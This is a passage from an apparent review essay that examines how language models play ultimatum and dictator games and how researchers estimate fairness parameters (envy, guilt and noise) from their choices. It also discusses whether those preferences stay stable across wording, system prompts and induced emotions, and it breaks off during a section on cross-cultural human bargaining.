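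Wang and colleagues took their human data and statistical test from Mei and colleagues' *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), an early comparison of chatbots with people across several games. The test repeatedly draws one answer from the model and one from the human players, then checks which is more common among humans. The model passes if its answer is at least as common as the human player's in more than half of the comparisons.

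GPT-4o passed this test in both bargaining games and in the two other games that Wang and colleagues included. But the test rewards common answers, so a model can pass by giving the same popular answer every time. Averaged over all the games, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers was about 5% of the available range, compared with 23% for people. Llama's was 22%, close to the human figure, yet it failed in two games, more than any other model. Passing shows that a model's individual answers would not look unusual coming from a person, but not that repeated runs of the model could replace a group of people.

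### Newer chatbots

The newest identifiable model in these experiments is from November 2025. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) replicated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer chatbots, some of which may be newer. The abstract lists them only as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, so their ages can't be determined.

All five models offered between 30% and 47%, and none showed the extreme patterns that Araujo and Uhlig reported. Gu suggests that training has moved models closer to human norms. That is possible, but most of Araujo and Uhlig's models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the experiments differ in the kind of model as well as its age. Also, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a recent commercial model, offered only 7.5%.

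The number of observations also needs explaining. Ten repetitions of 16 combinations for five chatbots would produce 800 offers, but the abstract reports 6,832.

The chatbots Gu tested all offered humans more than they offered AIs, by 4 to 25 percentage points. They also asked for 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a human responder. Gu interprets this as "identity internalization", meaning that the models have come to behave as if they were human. The offers have a simpler explanation. A proposer that expects humans to reject low offers more often than AIs do would offer humans more, whether or not it identified as human.

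Gu also reports that the chatbots forgo 25% to 63% of the feasible payoff. If the calculation is the same as Araujo and Uhlig's, generosity alone probably cannot explain the 63%. If responders accept every offer, a proposer whose offers average 47% can lose at most 47% of the feasible payoff, so a 63% loss would require some offers that were too low.

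## Turning choices into fairness parameters

Offer shares are hard to compare across games because the same attitude to fairness can produce different offers under different rules. Economists therefore look for a formula that explains a player's choices in several games. A popular one comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), which made inequity aversion a standard idea in economics. The formula has two parameters, one for envy and one for guilt. Three research teams have estimated both for language models, and two concluded that models show more guilt and less envy than people.

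### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Suppose a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*. Her utility, a number that is higher for outcomes she likes better, is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The first term is her own money. The expression max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she isn't behind, and the envy parameter α is the utility she loses per dollar of that gap. The last term does the same for the amount by which she is ahead, using the guilt parameter β. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. A player with α = 0.5 who gets $2 while the other gets $8 has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she would rather both got nothing, which gives her a utility of 0. With α = β = 0, she cares only about her own money.

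Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and that no player's β is larger than her α. A player with a β above 1 would throw away a dollar of her own just to reduce her lead by a dollar. The second assumption means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. It sounds plausible, but they did not derive it from data on individuals.

### Envy from the lowest acceptable share

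The responder's choice in the ultimatum game reveals α. Let the sum be 1 and the offer share *s*, which is less than half. If she accepts, she gets *s* and is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. At her minimum acceptable share she is indifferent between the two, which gives

α = *s* / (1 − 2*s*)

Someone who refuses anything below 25% therefore has an α of 0.5.

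Araujo and Uhlig did not estimate α, but the formula converts their mean minimum shares into rough values. DeepSeek's 16.5% gives 0.165 / 0.67, or about 0.25, and Mistral's 46.7% gives 0.467 / 0.066, or about 7.1. Mistral's minimum share is less than three times DeepSeek's, but its α is almost thirty times as large because the denominator approaches zero as *s* approaches half. A minimum of 50% gives no finite α. Even the most envious responder in this theory accepts an equal split, since there is no inequality to envy, so the formula cannot describe a model whose minimum share is more than half.

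The same curvature makes averages misleading, because converting the mean minimum share to α gives a lower figure than averaging the individual α values whenever responders differ. For example, two responders with minimum shares of 10% and 40% have α values of 0.125 and 2, which average about 1.06. Their mean minimum share of 25% gives an α of only 0.5.

Offers in whole dollars also leave a player's exact indifference point unknown. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had 72 people play four games for real money, including an ultimatum game over £20 in which each person accepted or rejected every whole-pound offer. A person who rejected £5 and accepted £6 is indifferent somewhere in between, so Blanco and colleagues used £5.50, which gives an α of 0.61. They set α to zero for people who accepted even £0, but noted that the true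 value could be negative, which would mean that the person was glad to see the other player do well.

A high threshold may have causes other than envy. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that moral concern can raise it, and if it has, the formula overestimates α.

### Guilt from dictator games

In the dictator game, a proposer who gives away a share *g* of no more than half keeps 1 − *g* and is ahead by 1 − 2*g*. His utility is

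*U* = (1 − *g*) − β(1 − 2*g*) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*

This is a straight line in *g*. If β is below 0.5, the line slopes down, so he keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, it slopes up, so he gives half. At exactly 0.5, he is indifferent between all the splits in that range. His offer therefore shows only which side of 0.5 his β is on.

The theory doesn't account for a person who gives away 20% or 30%, though it can still get the average about right. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of at least 0.5. If those people all gave half and everyone else gave nothing, the average would be 20%. Blanco and colleagues measured a share of 56%, which predicts an average of 28%. That is within the 25% to 31% range that Cochard and colleagues found in real dictator games.

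To measure β more finely, Blanco and colleagues changed the game. The dictator chose between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and an equal outcome in which both got the same amount, *x*. They offered this choice 21 times, with *x* running from £0 to £20. Keeping the £20 has a utility of 20 − 20β, and the equal outcome has a utility of *x*, so a person who is indifferent at *x* has

β = 1 − *x*/20

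A lower switching point means stronger guilt. Someone who switches to equal payoffs at £6 gives up £14 to remove a gap of £20, so their β is about 0.7. Someone who switches only at £18 has a β of about 0.1.

### Offers above half

A dictator who gives away more than half ends up with less than the recipient, so envy lowers his utility. Each extra dollar he gives costs him that dollar and widens the gap by two, so no positive α or β can make giving it worthwhile. The veto in the ultimatum game gives a proposer no reason to offer more than half either, since every responder in the theory accepts half. Blanco and colleagues left two of the 61 people they analysed out of their test of offers because both had offered more than half in the ultimatum game, which no value of β could explain.

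Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more flexible formula in 2002. In its simplest form, a player's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs,

*U* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *w* · *y*

where the weight *w* takes one value, ρ, when she is ahead and another, σ, when she is behind. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives back the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Charness and Rabin's version also allows σ to be positive, so that a player may value the other's gain even when the other already has more.

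A dictator with these preferences compares three options. Keeping everything is worth 1 − ρ, splitting equally is worth 0.5, and giving everything away is worth σ. With ρ = 0.7 and σ = 0.6, he gives everything away. The only offer above half that the formula can produce is 100%. An offer of 68%, the smaller Llama's average in the ultimatum game, needs further explanation, such as random variation, a mixture of very different answers or the risk of rejection.

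Expected rejection is a more plausible explanation for the high offers than generosity. Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more than 60% on average, but their minimums as responders were 47% and 36%. No single σ fits both behaviors, because giving away more than half for its own sake requires a σ above 0.5, while refusing a positive offer requires a σ below zero. Charness and Rabin's full model could explain both, because it lets a player withdraw her concern for somebody who has behaved badly, but it is simpler to assume that the proposers expected responders to be demanding.

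### Why ultimatum offers do not reveal guilt

An ultimatum proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half, regardless of what he expects the responder to accept. A proposer with a lower β offers the smallest share he expects her to accept. If he expects her to reject anything less than half, he also offers half, so the offer alone doesn't distinguish the two proposers.

Blanco and colleagues had this problem with human participants. So many responders rejected low offers that a completely selfish proposer would have earned most by offering half. A proposer who offered £6 to £9 would have earned between £9.00 and £9.60 on average, against £10 for an equal split. If proposers had known this, they would all have offered half, and their offers would have revealed nothing about β. In fact, 18 of the 33 people with a β above 0.5 offered half, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower β. The difference was not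 statistically significant.

The first estimates for language models nevertheless relied on ultimatum offers. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models from 2023 and early 2024, all since superseded, using sums of $2 to $10 and collecting 100 answers per prompt. They kept the six that could correctly calculate what each player would receive. They reasonably estimated α from the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time, and found less envy in most models than in people. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, so they described its α as extremely large and left it off their chart.

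For the guilt parameter, Ross and colleagues took the formula β = 1 − *x*/20 from Blanco and colleagues but replaced *x*/20 with the model's average offer share in the ultimatum game. This reverses the parameter's meaning, because a low *x* in the modified dictator game shows a large sacrifice for equality, while a low ultimatum offer shows a small one. GPT-4 offered 46% and gets a β of 0.54, while Llama 2 13B offered 56% and gets 0.44. A proposer who offered nothing would get the maximum β of 1.

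Ross and colleagues compared their estimates with Fehr and Schmidt's figures for people, whose average β is 0.315. Under their formula, any proposer who offers less than 68.5% has more guilt than that average person. The same formula gives people a β of 0.60 for their usual offer of about 40%, which is higher than the β of any of the six models. The finding that models have more guilt than people comes from using different methods for the two groups.

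The same problem probably affects Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play both roles with sums from $2 to $10, and estimated an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. They say that β rises with the proposer's willingness to share. However, Ross and colleagues' formula gives exactly 0.542 for an average offer of 45.8%, and Gemma's average offers were between 46% and 48% when Corazzini and colleagues gave the players genders. If they used that formula, the slightly higher β they found for female proposers would mean that these proposers offered slightly less, not that they cared more about others, as the paper concludes.

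Their α is doubtful for a different reason. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a responder with an α of 0.454 should refuse anything under 24% of the sum. Whole-dollar offers may explain the contradiction. For a responder who refuses $0 and accepts $1, the formula gives an α of 1 when the sum is $3 and 0.125 when it is $10. A responder with no envy could make the same choices. Gemma's answers are therefore consistent with an α of zero, and the estimate of 0.454 is probably a result of the small sums.

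### Random choice and the logit rule

So far each player has always chosen the option with the highest utility. Real players don't, and neither do language models that sample their answers. The logit rule allows for this by giving every option some probability, with better options more likely. If option *k* has utility *U*ₖ, its probability is

*P*(*k*) = exp(*U*ₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ/λ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. The noise parameter λ controls how random the choice is. When λ is near zero, the model almost always chooses the best option, and when λ is very large, it is about equally likely to choose any option.

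A responder with an α of 0.5 who is offered 20% gets a utility of 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 from accepting and zero from rejecting. Without noise, she always rejects. With λ = 0.1, she accepts about 27% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, about 45%. At an offer of 25%, she accepts half the time whatever λ is, so the offer at which acceptance passes 50% is a good basis for estimating α.

Noise distorts estimates more when they are based on average offers. A dictator who cares only about money and feels no guilt should give nothing. But if he chose at random among offers of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, he would give away half on average and look perfectly fair. Even with a moderate λ of 0.5, he gives away 31% on average, which is about as much as human dictators give. He cannot give less than nothing, so his mistakes all look like generosity. Anyone who estimates β without λ will therefore mistake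 some of this noise for a preference.

In an experiment with people, λ also reflects differences between them. Blanco and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all their participants and estimated an α of 0.91, a β of 0.38 and a λ of about £13, which is large for games with £20 at stake. Repeated answers from one language model contain no such differences, but how much they vary depends on the sampling temperature. When Ross and colleagues set the temperature to zero, each model's answers to a given prompt stopped varying. A λ estimated for a model therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

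### Estimates from dictator games

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), first circulated by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in 2025, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues avoided the problem with ultimatum offers by giving ten freely downloadable models a modified dictator game. The recipient can refuse her share, but the proposer then keeps the whole sum. To check comprehension, they also ran a "pie game", in which the proposer divides a pie and the other player chooses which portion to take. Even a selfish proposer should cut the pie in half, and all eight models whose results they report came close to doing so.

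In the dictator game, most models favored offers near half. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing. Some other models changed their offers depending on how the prompt described the situation. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% when it advised the proposer but gave around 45% when it was the proposer, so one value of β cannot describe both answers.

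Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula with the logit rule and concluded that nearly all the models were more averse to inequality than people are. They report the parameters as logarithms and use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the usual labels. Converted from logarithms, the guilt parameter is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and about 0.17 for Maverick. The envy parameter is between 1.1 and 3.3 for all nine. For people, they cite a review by Nunnari and Pozzi whose averages convert to about 0.42 and 0.49. It isn't clear whether they swapped the labels for these figures too, but most of the models' values are so much higher that it makes little difference.

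Taken literally, these guilt parameters are very unusual. Anyone with a value above 1 would rather both players got nothing than keep £20 while the other player got nothing. Only two of the 61 people in Blanco and colleagues' experiment made that choice.

The estimates can't be taken literally, because a dictator game over a fixed sum does not contain enough information to estimate guilt (β), envy (α) and noise (λ) separately. As offers increase, the logarithm of their probability rises at a rate of (2β − 1)/λ up to half the sum, then falls at a rate of (1 + 2α)/λ. Only these two rates can be estimated from the data, and they are not enough to determine three unknowns. For Phi 4, a Microsoft model, the published estimates are equivalent to β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but values of 0.81, 0.24 and 0.10 predict the same probability for every offer, apart from rounding. The first set makes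 Phi 4 far more envious than the average person, and the second makes it less envious. The small standard errors that Cook and colleagues report for most models don't show that the estimates are unique, since a computer search that always starts from the same point can keep stopping at the same arbitrary solution.

The offers do show whether the guilt parameter is above or below 0.5. If the formula is right, the parameter is above 0.5 for eight models and below 0.5 for Maverick. It must also be below 0.5 for Gemma 3, although Cook and colleagues could not fit any parameters to that model because its offers never varied. When a model's answers are all identical, a smaller λ always fits better, so there is no best estimate.

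Blanco and colleagues' modified game would solve the problem, because it varies how much a model gives up by choosing the equal outcome. The value of *x* at which the model chooses that outcome half the time gives β, and how sharply its choices change around that value gives λ. None of the three teams used this game on language models.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified one offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance would matter in an ultimatum game, but here a rejection costs the proposer nothing. If Phi 4 gave money away to avoid a harmless rejection, its offer is weak evidence about guilt, even though it came from a dictator game.

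### Comparing models with people

The figures for people are less reliable than comparisons with them suggest. Fehr and Schmidt's averages of 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β come from a distribution they chose to match earlier experiments. According to Blanco and colleagues, Fehr and Schmidt derived α from ultimatum rejections and β from ultimatum offers, which divide people into only three broad groups. Blanco and colleagues measured a similar distribution of α but found significantly more people with a high β. Their participants switched to the equal outcome at about £11 on average, which puts the average β slightly below 0.5. A β of 0.54 would not be remarkable compared with that average.

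Gemma's guilt parameter (β) is higher than its envy parameter (α), which Corazzini and colleagues also treat as a reversal of the human pattern. But guilt is lower than envy in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of human preferences because they assumed it would be. When Blanco and colleagues measured both parameters in the same people, 23 of the 61 had more guilt than envy, and the two were uncorrelated.

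The evidence that models are less envious than people is better, because it comes from the offers they accept. Comparing minimum shares directly is safest because it avoids the distortion from averaging. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, the least envious 30% of people have an α below 0.4, which corresponds to a minimum share below 22%. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the mean minimum share was below 22% for GPT-5 mini, the larger Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, but not for Mistral or the smaller Llama.

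The best evidence for guilt comes from dictator games. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o split the money evenly and set a minimum acceptable offer of $1, which implies a β of at least 0.5 and an α of no more than about 0.01. These values closely fit the claim of more guilt and less envy. DeepSeek-R1 does not fit the claim, because it gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, though their prompt encouraged low offers.

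A model's parameters can also change with the situation. When the larger Llama played for itself against an AI, its minimum share for $10 gives an α of 0.02. For $10,000, its minimum was above half, which the formula can't express.

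## Whether the measured preferences are stable

An estimate of a model's envy or guilt is useful only if it still holds when people use the model differently. A stable model might give the same answer when a researcher repeats the question, rewords it, or changes the roles and the stakes, and its preferences might stay the same in a new version. A model can be stable in one of these ways but not the others.

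Repetition is the easiest test and the least informative, since at a temperature of zero almost any model repeats itself, whatever its preferences are.

To test whether wording affects a model's choices, a researcher changes the game's description but keeps the players, moves and payoffs the same. A model whose preferences depend only on how much each player receives should then make the same choice.

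Answers may reasonably change when the roles or stakes change, so the test is whether one set of preferences can explain them all. Polachek and colleagues found that only five of their ten models adjusted their offers sensibly to the responder's veto. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar inconsistency in trade. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, would pay $7.89 on average for a set of household objects but would sell the same objects for $5.17, so anyone could make money by buying them from it and selling them back. People, by contrast, usually ask more for an object than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves.

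There is less evidence on whether preferences are stable across versions of the same model. Phelps (2025) reports that three versions of GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat differently in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much of the variation belongs to the model

Suppose researchers give several models the same game in several wordings and repeat each prompt. They can then split the variance of the offers, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean, into four parts:

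*V*(total) = *V*(model) + *V*(wording) + *V*(model × wording) + *V*(repetition)

*V*(model) measures how far the models' averages lie from the overall mean. *V*(wording) measures how far a wording shifts all the models' answers together. The model × wording interaction measures how much a wording's effect differs between models. *V*(repetition) measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt is repeated exactly.

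The offers in this table, in percent of the sum, are invented. Each model answers each wording twice.

| Invented data | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50, 54 | 38, 42 | 46 |
| Model B | 30, 34 | 34, 38 | 34 |
| Average | 42 | 38 | 40 |

- **Model:** the models' averages, 46 and 34, are each 6 points from 40, so *V*(model) is 36.
- **Wording:** the averages of 42 and 38 are each 2 points from 40, so *V*(wording) is 4.
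- **Interaction:** model A averages 46, and wording 1 adds 2 points overall, so we would expect 48 from model A under wording 1. It actually averages 52, which is 4 points away. The other three combinations are also 4 points away from what we would expect, so the interaction is 16.
- **Repetition:** every answer is 2 points from the average of its pair, so *V*(repetition) is 4.

The total is 60, of which the model accounts for 36, or 60%. The interaction accounts for 27%, and wording and repetition account for about 7% each.

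The interaction does the most damage to comparisons between models. A wording that raised every offer by 10 points would leave the gap between A and B unchanged, but here the gap is 20 points under wording 1 and only 4 under wording 2. If researchers use *k* wordings and repeat each one *n* times, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that belongs to the models is

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × wording)/*k* + *V*(repetition)/(*kn*)]

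Asking a question in different ways is more useful than repeating it many times in the same words. With the invented figures, asking one wording twice gives 67%. Asking it a thousand times raises this only to 69%, while asking ten wordings twice each raises it to 95%.

These shares depend on which models and wordings the researchers chose. Adding one very selfish model would increase the share attributed to differences between models without making any model more stable. In a small sample of real data, the averages also contain some noise from variation between repetitions, which a proper analysis subtracts.

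### Seven games in forty descriptions

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested rewording on seven games. For each game, they wrote a basic version and prepared 40 other descriptions, most of them with ChatGPT. In one description of the dictator game, the model has received a surprise performance bonus, and in another it has money left over from a research project. In both, it may keep everything or give any part to "Recipient #27". The sum varied at random between $250 and $2,000.

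By portability, Dong and colleagues mean how well a model's behavior under some descriptions predicts its behavior under another. They measured it in four steps:

1. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's choice from the numbers in the game, such as the sum, using data from several descriptions.
2. They fitted a second formula using 70% of the data from a new description.
3. They used both formulas to predict the remaining 30% of choices under the new description and sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins.
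4. They counted how often each actual choice *a* occurred together with each prediction bin *b*. If *P*(*a*, *b*) is this frequency for the first formula and *Q*(*a*, *b*) for the second, the score is ½ Σ |*P*(*a*, *b*) − *Q*(*a*, *b*)|.

A score of 0 means the two formulas produce the same frequencies, and a score of 1 means the frequencies do not overlap. Lower scores are better. The table gives the average for four models: GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. In half of the tests, the prompt included an instruction to reason in writing before answering, and the last column shows how this changed the score.

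| Game | The model's decision | Average score | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which of two gambles to take | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | A number close to a set multiple of the group's average | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two-by-two game | One of two moves, with all payoffs listed | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods | How much to put into a shared pool | 0.464 | −0.067 |
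| Ultimatum | How much to offer | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | How much to give | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, who may return some | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The average over all games was 0.349, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.308 for the smaller Llama to 0.437 for Gemma. Dong and colleagues conclude that descriptions matter most in games that bring to mind fairness, cooperation or reciprocity.

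The scoring probably exaggerates this pattern, because it uses the exact amount that the model chose. Suppose a model gives $437 in only one test case, and the two formulas predict $430 and $436. If a bin boundary falls between those predictions, the case counts as a complete mismatch. A lottery has only two choices, so many cases share each choice and small mismatches tend to cancel out. The four games with the worst scores are the four in which the model names an amount of money.

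Dong and colleagues also compared the sizes of the prediction errors. Of the seven games, the gap was largest in the ultimatum game, where a formula from other descriptions had errors about 3.6% larger on average than a formula from the same description, and smallest in the lottery, at 0.3%. Descriptions therefore probably matter more for ultimatum offers than for gambles, but by less than the main scores suggest.

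They also measured something similar to the variance shares above. Adding the description to a formula that already included the numbers in the game explained a further 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices when models answered directly, and 3.4 points when they reasoned first. These figures may understate the description's effect on offer shares. In four of the games, choices are in dollars and the sums vary four- to tenfold, so the sum alone accounts for much of the variation.

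Written reasoning improved the average score from 0.373 to 0.326 (lower is better) but worsened scores in the ultimatum game. GPT-4.1 nano's score in that game rose from about 0.28 to 0.49. The models mentioned fairness in 89% of their written reasoning there, and Dong and colleagues suspect that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to the story around the money. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, scored well in the lottery, the beauty contest and the two-by-two game. Dong and colleagues did not test it in the dictator or ultimatum game, so its results provide little evidence about whether better reasoning makes fairness preferences more stable.

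In their theory, a model that serves its user perfectly responds only to the payoffs. This holds if the user cares only about the final amounts, but someone who cares about fairness might reasonably keep more of a bonus she earned than of leftover project money. People's offers also changed when Güth and a colleague auctioned the roles in the ultimatum game. A poor portability score is therefore evidence against the model having a preference that depends only on payoffs, but not against it having a preference about fairness.

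### The system prompt

Companies usually give a chatbot a long system prompt, which most laboratory experiments leave out. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight system prompts on eight models in a dictator game over $10. One prompt was empty, three were very short, and four came from real products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers from each model under each system prompt.

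Most models tended to split the money equally under every system prompt. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. The DeepSeek product prompt made several models much more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and the Grok prompt had a similar effect on those two. The Claude prompt changed little even though it was also one of the longer prompts, so length alone does not explain the effect.

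The paper is not entirely consistent about which models the system prompts affected. It lists Llama 3 among the models that the DeepSeek and Grok prompts made more generous, but also gives Llama as an example of a model that system prompts did not significantly affect.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the amount and the unit, including several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash's offers were erratic. It gave away a larger share of larger amounts, which people do not do, and a far larger share when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency.

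Part of the erratic behavior could be measurement error, because each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers. All eight models are now several generations old. Still, the experiment shows why a researcher who tests a model under a one-line system prompt cannot assume that a company's chatbot built on that model will divide money the same way.

### Induced emotions

Sad people reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game than people in a neutral or happy mood, and disgust has a similar effect. Tak and colleagues tested whether they could produce the same changes in language models, either by prompting a model to simulate an emotion or by using a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations to shift its behavior.

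The main results come from Qwen3-4B, which reasoned in writing before it answered. As a responder, it rejected more unfair offers under induced sadness and disgust. As a dictator, it gave more under sadness, which also agrees with some experiments on people. Angry people allocate less to welfare recipients and sad people allocate more, but steering Qwen3-4B towards either emotion made it allocate more. Prompts had no clear effect on its welfare decisions.

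Across all the tasks, which included gambles and moral judgments, prompts often had extreme effects. A model told to feel even mild fear stopped gambling altogether. Steering vectors had smaller and less reliable effects, but these looked more like the changes seen in people.

The model's written reasoning suggests why. After an emotional prompt, the model reasoned calmly about how a frightened or sad person ought to choose, and chose that way. Its rejections may reflect what it has read about sad people. This explanation fits the steering results less well, because the prompts in those tests didn't mention an emotion and the reasoning took on an emotional tone.

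Tak and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices remained consistent, for instance whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Induced emotion reduced this consistency slightly, and stronger emotion reduced it more. Models that reasoned before answering were much more consistent than models that did not. An emotional prompt therefore seems mainly to move a reasoning model from one fairly coherent set of preferences to another.

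### A stable order with an unstable strength

A model's ranking of its options may be more stable than its probability of choosing each one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found this pattern in twelve models that chose between investment portfolios. Their experiment measured attitudes to risk, not fairness, but it separated the two kinds of stability unusually clearly.

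Each prompt listed two portfolios, A and B, with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The model answered with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. For the other five, they asked repeatedly and counted the answers. They then assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

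*V* = μ − *b*(μ² + σ²)

where a higher *b* means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with *b* ranging from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to matter. Between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 25%, the formula predicts that Qwen will usually take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

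The models ranked portfolios very consistently. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it. Eleven models ranked sets of three portfolios without contradiction at least 95% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86% of the time.

The strength of the preferences was not consistent. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B. Buchanan and Foster scored this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed threefold. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-4o at 0.30. Across three wordings of the question, Qwen3 14B's rankings were free of contradictions at least 96% of the time, but its score on the third-portfolio test varied between 0.32 and 0.48.

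Many models also favored one position in the list. When A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A user who asks only once doesn't get this correction, so the order of the options may decide the answer when they are nearly equal.

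The estimates also differ between versions. Gemma 2 9B has a *b* of 0.008 and Gemma 4 31B has 0.004, though the models differ in size as well as age. Buchanan and Foster requested one Google model under a name ending in "latest". A provider can redirect such a name to a newer release, so anyone repeating the experiment might unknowingly test a different model.

If fairness preferences behave in the same way, rewording should change a responder's minimum acceptable share less than it changes the exact probability that the responder accepts a given offer. Average offers would be less reliable, because they also depend on the noise parameter λ. In the earlier example of a dictator who feels no guilt, a new wording that lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut his average gift from 31% to 6%.

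But Buchanan and Foster did not let the model reason before answering, and portfolios give a model few moral cues. Dong and colleagues found that lottery choices were more consistent across descriptions than ultimatum offers were, so stable attitudes to risk are only weak evidence of stable attitudes to fairness.

### No preference, or one that depends on context

These results could mean that a model has no preference about fairness independent of the prompt, and that each prompt produces whatever answer usually goes with such text. They could also mean that the model has a preference that varies predictably with context, as people's preferences do.

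The difference in answers between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" is the best evidence that some answers don't reflect any preference, since no view about fairness could justify it. The effect of product system prompts is also evidence of this, unless those prompts contain something relevant to generosity.

Other changes have a recognizable direction. Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social context of a dictator game reliably led models to keep more money. A person who gives to benefit somebody else might well do the same. Sadness and disgust changed Qwen3-4B's rejections in the direction seen in people, although a model could produce that result by imitating published findings.

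To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to predict a model's choices under descriptions not used in the estimate. Dong and colleagues' test of how much the description explains cannot do this, because it estimates a separate adjustment for each description, using choices made under that description. A better test would record features that might matter morally, such as who earned the money and whether the recipient helped, and use them to predict offers under new descriptions. Accurate predictions would show that α and β vary with those features in a known way.

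The answer probably differs between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's dictator choices fit the first reading better. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave about half under nearly every system prompt, amount and unit, which is hard to explain if the prompt determines everything. But a model that always splits money equally when asked to divide it would be just as stable, and its choices would not show how much it would give up for equality when equality became expensive.

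## Language, nationality and culture

If a model's fairness preferences vary with context, its offers might change with the language of the prompt or a nationality mentioned in it, because people in different societies divide money differently. Whether such a change resembles human cultural differences depends on how people in those societies play.

### Bargaining in fifteen small-scale societies

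*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Field researchers gave proposers the equivalent of one or two days' wages to divide. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

Responses varied widely too. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as low ones. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot reasonably explain the refusals of high offers, because a responder offered 60% is ahead of the proposer by 20% of the sum and would refuse only if her guilt parameter (β) were above 3.

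Henrich and colleagues suggest that people treated the game like a familiar situation. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses, so people often refuse such gifts. Hadza hunters share meat partly because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the game, they made low offers and often refused them.

To explain the differences in offers, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by market integration, meaning how much people rely on buying and selling, and by how much they gain from working together. The Lamelara, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, depend heavily on cooperation, while the Machiguenga rarely work with anyone outside the family. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure. Together the two rankings explained 68% of the variance in average offers, though this figure is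 rough because the study covered so few societies. Individual traits such as sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

Henrich argues in an essay that the games measure norms for cash dealings with strangers, and that someone who keeps the money may be favoring family and friends. A low offer in these societies therefore does not show that people are selfish in general.

### How much geography explains

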